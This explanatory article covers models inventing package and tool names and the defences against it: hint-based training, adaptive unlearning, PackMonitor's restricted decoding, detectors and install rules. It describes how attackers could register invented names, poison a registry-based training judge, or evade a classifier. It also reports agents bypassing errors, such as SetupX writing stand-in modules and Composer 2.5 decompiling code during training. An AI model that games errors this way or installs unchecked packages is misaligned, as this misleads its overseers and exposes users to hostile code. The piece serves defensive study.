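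Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that targets the specific mistake. Its example is a long coding session in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The wrong call barely affects the final reward.

Cursor therefore goes back to the point just before the wrong call and inserts a short reminder listing the available tools. The reminder lowers the probability the model gives to the missing tool and raises the probability of a suitable replacement. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, so that its probabilities without the reminder move towards these.

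Suppose the model has a 30% chance of calling the missing tool, and the reminder cuts this to 2%. Training lowers the model's chance of making the call without the reminder from 30% towards 2%, even if the session later succeeded. In the late-orders example, the same method could discourage the invented filter in all four attempts that used it, although training on their final scores alone would not.

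The method needs a hint that leads to the right answer. For tools and documented parameters, the hint can list every valid name. PyPI has far too many packages to list, so a hint about an invented package would have to suggest a few suitable existing ones or tell the model to look the name up.

Cursor used such hints for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, but has not reported how much calls to missing tools fell. It also changed other parts of the training, so comparing Composer 2.5 with its predecessor would not isolate the effect of the hints.

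### Using the registry as a judge

For packages, the registry can provide the correction directly. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their method adaptive unlearning. A model answers coding prompts, a program looks up each package it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list, and training then treats valid and invented names differently:

total loss = 1.00 × loss on valid names + 1.25 × penalty on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other text

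Training lowers the total. The losses on valid names and other text are the ordinary prediction loss, so lowering them makes the model more likely to write the same text again. The penalty on an invented name works out as

penalty = log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets the strength. If β is 1, the penalty starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once the name is ten times less likely. The pressure fades as the name disappears, which helps protect the model's other abilities.

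The model trains on each batch of answers several times before writing new ones. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

| Model | Invented packages before | Invented packages after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

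Both parts of the correction mattered. The smaller model's rate fell to 12.1% when it trained only on the reward for valid names, and to 12.4% when it trained only on the penalty for invented names. As in the text adventures, models did best when they got both a correction and a usable alternative.

The test's main weakness is its prompts. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts that produced many invented names, and ChatGPT wrote two variations of each for the final test. The results show that the correction still works when the prompts are reworded, but not that it works on unrelated tasks. The rates also come mostly from asking the model to list packages, as in the 2024 baseline.

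The correction also affected more than package names. By the paper's measure, the smaller model's answers to general instructions changed about 70% as much as its answers about packages. Its coding output changed much less.

### How registered names corrupt the correction

An attacker can reverse this training signal by registering an invented name before the researchers save their copy of the list. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning". Suppose a model often invents `_sheetfixer_`, and an attacker publishes a package under that name in time. The program then labels the name as valid, so training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package.

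People rarely register invented names, so few labels would be wrong, but a single wrong label on a common name could affect everyone who uses the trained model.

Using an old copy of the list would exclude recent attacks, but it would also teach the model to avoid real packages published since then. A safer rule would be to reinforce only packages with a long record of legitimate use and leave unfamiliar new ones out of training.

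Removed malware creates a similar problem on npm. A program that checks only whether a name exists would reinforce the 13 names from Churilov's study that now belong to placeholders. Spracklen and colleagues used only PyPI, so this did not affect their results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same weakness if agents can install packages from a live registry. If an attacker has registered a package name that the agent invents, the install produces no error, so the attempt continues and may still earn a reward. The attacker's code would also run on the training machine.

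### Names that cause no error, and errors that agents avoid

None of these methods gets a useful signal from a service that silently ignores unknown parameters, because it returns no error message. As with a lenient simulator, training can still discourage the invented filter if the scoring procedure checks the spreadsheet.

If someone has registered a package name that the agent invented, the first error may be about a missing function, when the real problem is the package itself. The agent could then search the stranger's package for a similar function and rewrite the script around it, without checking whether it should be using that package at all.

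Agents can also make an error disappear without correcting the name. SetupX did this in Matter's tests when it wrote stand-ins for missing packages. Composer 2.5 found other unexpected workarounds during training, on tasks where it had to rebuild deleted features. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API.

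Composer's workarounds led it to real names, but an agent that writes a stand-in for a missing package keeps the invented name in use. If the agent writes its own `_sheetfixer_` module, the import works and the late-orders script may produce a correct spreadsheet. But if someone copies the script to another machine without the module, Python again reports that `_sheetfixer_` is missing, and the next agent or developer may try to install it from PyPI.

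## Tests of safeguards: registry checks, restricted decoding and install rules

Software can prevent a model from naming a package that doesn't exist, but stopping an agent from installing the wrong existing package is much harder. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cut the rate of invented packages in install commands to zero for five models, but it accepts every name on PyPI's list, including any that attackers have registered.

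### How restricted decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Restricted decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the software picks.

PackMonitor does this only inside install commands. A parser follows the model's output and starts checking package names against a list when `pip install` appears in a code block. Liu and colleagues used PyPI's list, which had 706,618 names at the time.

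Suppose the list held only three spreadsheet libraries, `openpyxl`, `pyexcel` and `xlsxwriter`, and the model had just written `pip install`. The probabilities here are made up.

| Next token | Probability before | Could it start a listed name? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_sheet` | 70% | No | 0% |
| `open` | 20% | Yes, `openpyxl` | 67% |
| `py` | 6% | Yes, `pyexcel` | 20% |
| `xl` | 4% | Yes, `xlsxwriter` | 13% |

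If the software picks `open`, the next token has to continue the name `openpyxl`. The model can't end the line after `open`, because PackMonitor allows a space or a new line only after a complete name.

To make this fast, PackMonitor converts the list into a map of which characters can follow each partial name. Building the map for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, but loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

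Liu and colleagues compared PackMonitor with two simpler defences. One adds the names of real packages to the prompt, and the other asks the model to check its own answer. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from a program that searches for ones likely to produce invented package names. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | No defence | Real names in the prompt | Self-check | Both | PackMonitor |
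|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

The design guarantees the zeros, since a model can't write a name that isn't on the list. CodeLlama's 1.3% with both simpler defences is less impressive than it looks, because the model named only 231 packages, down from 1,004.

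PackMonitor slowed answers by 7–28%, adding 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, did not change for any model. This is unsurprising, because its tasks don't require install commands and PackMonitor would rarely have switched on. Retraining can reduce coding ability more. When Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented packages, its rate of inventing them fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. Their later method, adaptive unlearning, largely avoids this loss.

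### What the list lets through

Liu and colleagues tested whether the packages existed, but not whether they suited the task. The list has 700,000 names, so a model that starts to write an invented name can often finish on a real one that looks similar. PackMonitor may therefore turn an install command that would have failed harmlessly on an unregistered name into one that fetches the wrong package.

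As in adaptive unlearning, an old list excludes new packages, and a fresh one includes names that attackers have just registered. Developers also have to add their company's private packages by hand.

So far, PackMonitor covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not dependency files or complete agent sessions. Its published grammar accepts only package names separated by spaces, so it would have to be extended to allow version numbers. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the company running the model would usually have to install it.

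### Strict schemas for tool calls

A strict tool schema works in the same way, with a much shorter list. Suppose an agent calls a tool, `list_orders`, whose schema allows only the parameters `limit`, `page` and `status`. When the model starts a parameter name, the software allows only tokens that lead to one of those three. The model can't write `placeholder_late_only`, even if it assigns that name a high probability.

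The schema restricts values much less. If `status` accepts any text, the model can write `status="placeholder_late"`, inventing a value instead of a parameter name. If the schema lists the permitted values as `open`, `shipped` and `cancelled`, the model may choose `open`. The call is valid, but it returns open orders whether or not they are late.

A strict schema can therefore replace a visible error with a wrong result. The agent gets a normal reply, whereas without the schema a strict service would have rejected the invented filter and the agent could have reconsidered. The schema blocks valid calls only when it is out of date and lacks a parameter that the service has added.

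Restricted decoding can also cover methods. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 system that analyses a project's code while the model writes and excludes methods that aren't available. Such a system needs the library's code, just as PackMonitor needs a list of packages.

### Why a registry lookup is not enough

The simplest safeguard looks up each package name before the install and stops the install if the registry has no such package. Tim Schipper, a software developer, tried this in 2026 on a month of his own agents' sessions. The agents had proposed 121 install commands with 34 different package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a tool he had written but never published.

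A lookup also passes packages unrelated to the task. Schipper points out that `tabula` on PyPI formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, while people who want to extract tables from PDF files need `tabula-py`.

*Names Can Hurt* (August 2026) adds a classifier as a second layer to catch such packages. The detector first looks up the name on PyPI. If the package exists, the classifier examines ten features, including the name's length, its similarity to popular names, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. If the package doesn't exist, the detector checks a table of 24 import names, such as `cv2`, before labeling the name as invented.

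The detector ran inside a small coding agent with Llama 3.1 8B. If the detector flagged a package, the model tried again with more randomness, and after a second failure the larger Llama 3.3 70B took over. On 300 prompts, the agent produced code without flagged packages in 76% of runs:

| Stage | Runs that ended without a flagged package |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 186 |
| Retry by the same model | 28 |
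| Larger model | 14 |
| Total | 228 of 300 |

The larger model helped in only 14 of the 85 cases it received. In the others, it often generated the same made-up names as the smaller model. The detector itself determined which runs were clean, so a run with a wrong package that it missed would count as a success.

Of the detector's 179 flags, 90 were for packages that exist on PyPI. Of those 90, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of well-known libraries. The detector reads import lines as well as install commands, so it may have flagged correct code in many of these cases. The count therefore doesn't mean that attackers have registered half of the names that models invent. The flags would still be useful warnings to an agent about to install a package under its import name.

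The classifier is also easy to evade. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link account for 82% of its signal, and a simple rule using only those two did just as well. PyPI's public data usually gives the number of maintainers as zero, so the result may often depend on the GitHub link, which an attacker can add. The study did not test this. It was also small, with one pair of models, handwritten prompts and at most 12 invented packages in each of the classifier's test sets.

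### A probability for each warning

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* gives each warning a probability, so that a company can block the likely cases and send the others to a person. These are its starting values:

| What the detector finds | Probability that the package is invented or hostile |
|---|---|
| The name is not on PyPI | 0.98 |
| The name is not on PyPI, but one that differs by a single character is | 0.99 |
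| The lookup failed | 0.50 |
| The package is under 180 days old and has one release | 0.40 |
| The package is under 180 days old and names no author | 0.30 |
| The package is under 180 days old and has almost no description | 0.25 |

The researchers set the last three values by judgement. The 0.30 is treated as if it came from ten past cases, three of them bad. If people then reviewed 20 such warnings and found every package harmless, the value would fall to 3 ÷ 30 = 0.10.

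In a test on 1,734 pieces of code, the rules for new packages added ten warnings, all about the same two packages. The prompts had asked for both by name, and nobody has established whether either is harmful. The study counted the ten warnings as errors because PyPI lists the packages, which lowered the share of correct warnings from 95.6% to 91.5%. The test shows that the rules can flag new packages, but not that they can distinguish harmful packages from harmless ones.

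That distinction matters because hostile packages are rare. By the earlier estimate from Churilov's data, 10,000 package mentions would include about 9,600 valid ones and 4 invented names that someone has since registered. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of valid packages would raise about 96 false alarms to catch those 4.

### Install rules

Package managers have added several rules that don't depend on what the model writes. Most target attackers who take over popular packages, so they work less well against invented names. They also have to take effect before the package is installed. Bagmar and Saraf tested a program that inspects install commands before they run, and it caught ten of the eleven attack scenarios it was meant to stop.

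**Waiting periods.** pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, ignores any version less than a day old by default, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. npm's own installer has a similar setting, `min-release-age`, which npm's *Config* lists as off by default. For Python, InfoQ (2026) reports that pip 26.1 can ignore versions less than seven days old if the user adds `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D`. Willison lists equivalents in Yarn, Bun, Deno and uv.

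pnpm's documentation justifies the delay by saying that malware is usually detected quickly. That is more likely for a hijacked version of a popular package, which thousands of people download within hours, than for an invented name with a few downloads a week. If a hostile package stays up for six months, a seven-day wait covers only the first 4% of that time.

The delay also holds back valid updates. If it blocks a security fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version and reports an error, although users can exempt packages they trust. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to protect against Python supply chain attacks with uv*, uv doesn't mention the waiting period when the wait causes an install to fail. An agent could therefore conclude that a real version doesn't exist.

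**Install scripts.** npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user approves them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July. pnpm has the same rule. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) warned that this breaks some legitimate packages because it also stops them from compiling code during installation. For Python, pip's *Secure installs* recommends `--only-binary :all:`, which blocks packages that pip would have to build from source.

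Blocking install scripts gives little protection to an agent that reruns its program right after installing a package, since importing the package can also run the hostile code. Nor does it stop `npx` from running a package it has just downloaded.

**Approved lists and pinned versions.** With `--require-hashes`, pip installs a package only if its file matches a fingerprint in the project's requirements file. That list of fingerprints acts as an approved list, since a newly invented name isn't in it. pnpm recommends a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. This also helps if the owner of a harmless package later publishes a hostile update.

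These rules fail if the agent can edit the list, as with the dependency lists that Claude Code relies on. So a person has to approve additions, which delays each new package.

Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a package's first upload. According to Robert, a software blogger, PyPI stops owners from adding files to releases more than 14 days old. This would prevent someone who took over an abandoned package from adding malware to its old releases, but not from publishing a new release.

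Isolated environments, like Cursor's sandbox, limit the damage from a bad install, especially if they contain no passwords or company files. GitHub is testing a firewall that logs the network traffic of automated jobs but can't block it yet. The logs could reveal a package sending data to an unknown address.

### One name in three states

Suppose a model invents the package name `_sheetfixer_` and an agent tries to install it. The table shows what each safeguard would do if nobody had registered the name, if an honest developer had used it in 2012 for an unrelated tool, or if an attacker had registered it six days ago. Most entries are inferences from the documentation and published designs.

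| Safeguard | Unregistered | Registered in 2012 | Registered six days ago | Valid installs it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Private packages |
| PackMonitor with today's list | Makes the model choose another name | Allows it | Allows it | Private packages, unless added |
| PackMonitor with a month-old list | Makes the model choose another name | Allows it | Makes the model choose another name | Also packages under a month old |
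| Classifier in *Names Can Hurt* | First layer stops it | Probably flags it if it has no GitHub link | The same | Many small or new projects |
| Calibrated detector | Warns at 0.98 | No warning | Warns at up to 0.40 | New projects, if the company blocks at that level |
| One-day wait | pip or npm fails anyway | Allows it | Allows it | Versions under a day old |
| Seven-day wait | pip or npm fails anyway | Allows it | Stops it for one more day | Versions under a week old, including fixes |
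| No install scripts | pip or npm fails anyway | Allows it | Delays the code until the import | Packages that need a build step |
| List approved by a person | Stops it | Stops it, unless the person approves it | The same | Every new package until approval |

For the unregistered name, a lookup mainly saves the agent a failed command.

A longer wait before installation is the easiest protection against the six-day-old package. A 30-day wait would block it for another 24 days, but would also delay valid updates by a month. The attacker can also wait out the 30 days, after which only the classifier, the calibrated detector or a person might notice the package.

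The waiting periods and the calibrated detector would miss the package from 2012 because it is too old. A person might also approve it because of its long, harmless history. Catching it requires comparing the package with the task. An agent could download a prebuilt copy and, without importing it, check whether it contains the functions that the agent's script calls. An unrelated package would almost certainly fail that check, but an attacker who has seen what models write could include the expected functions.
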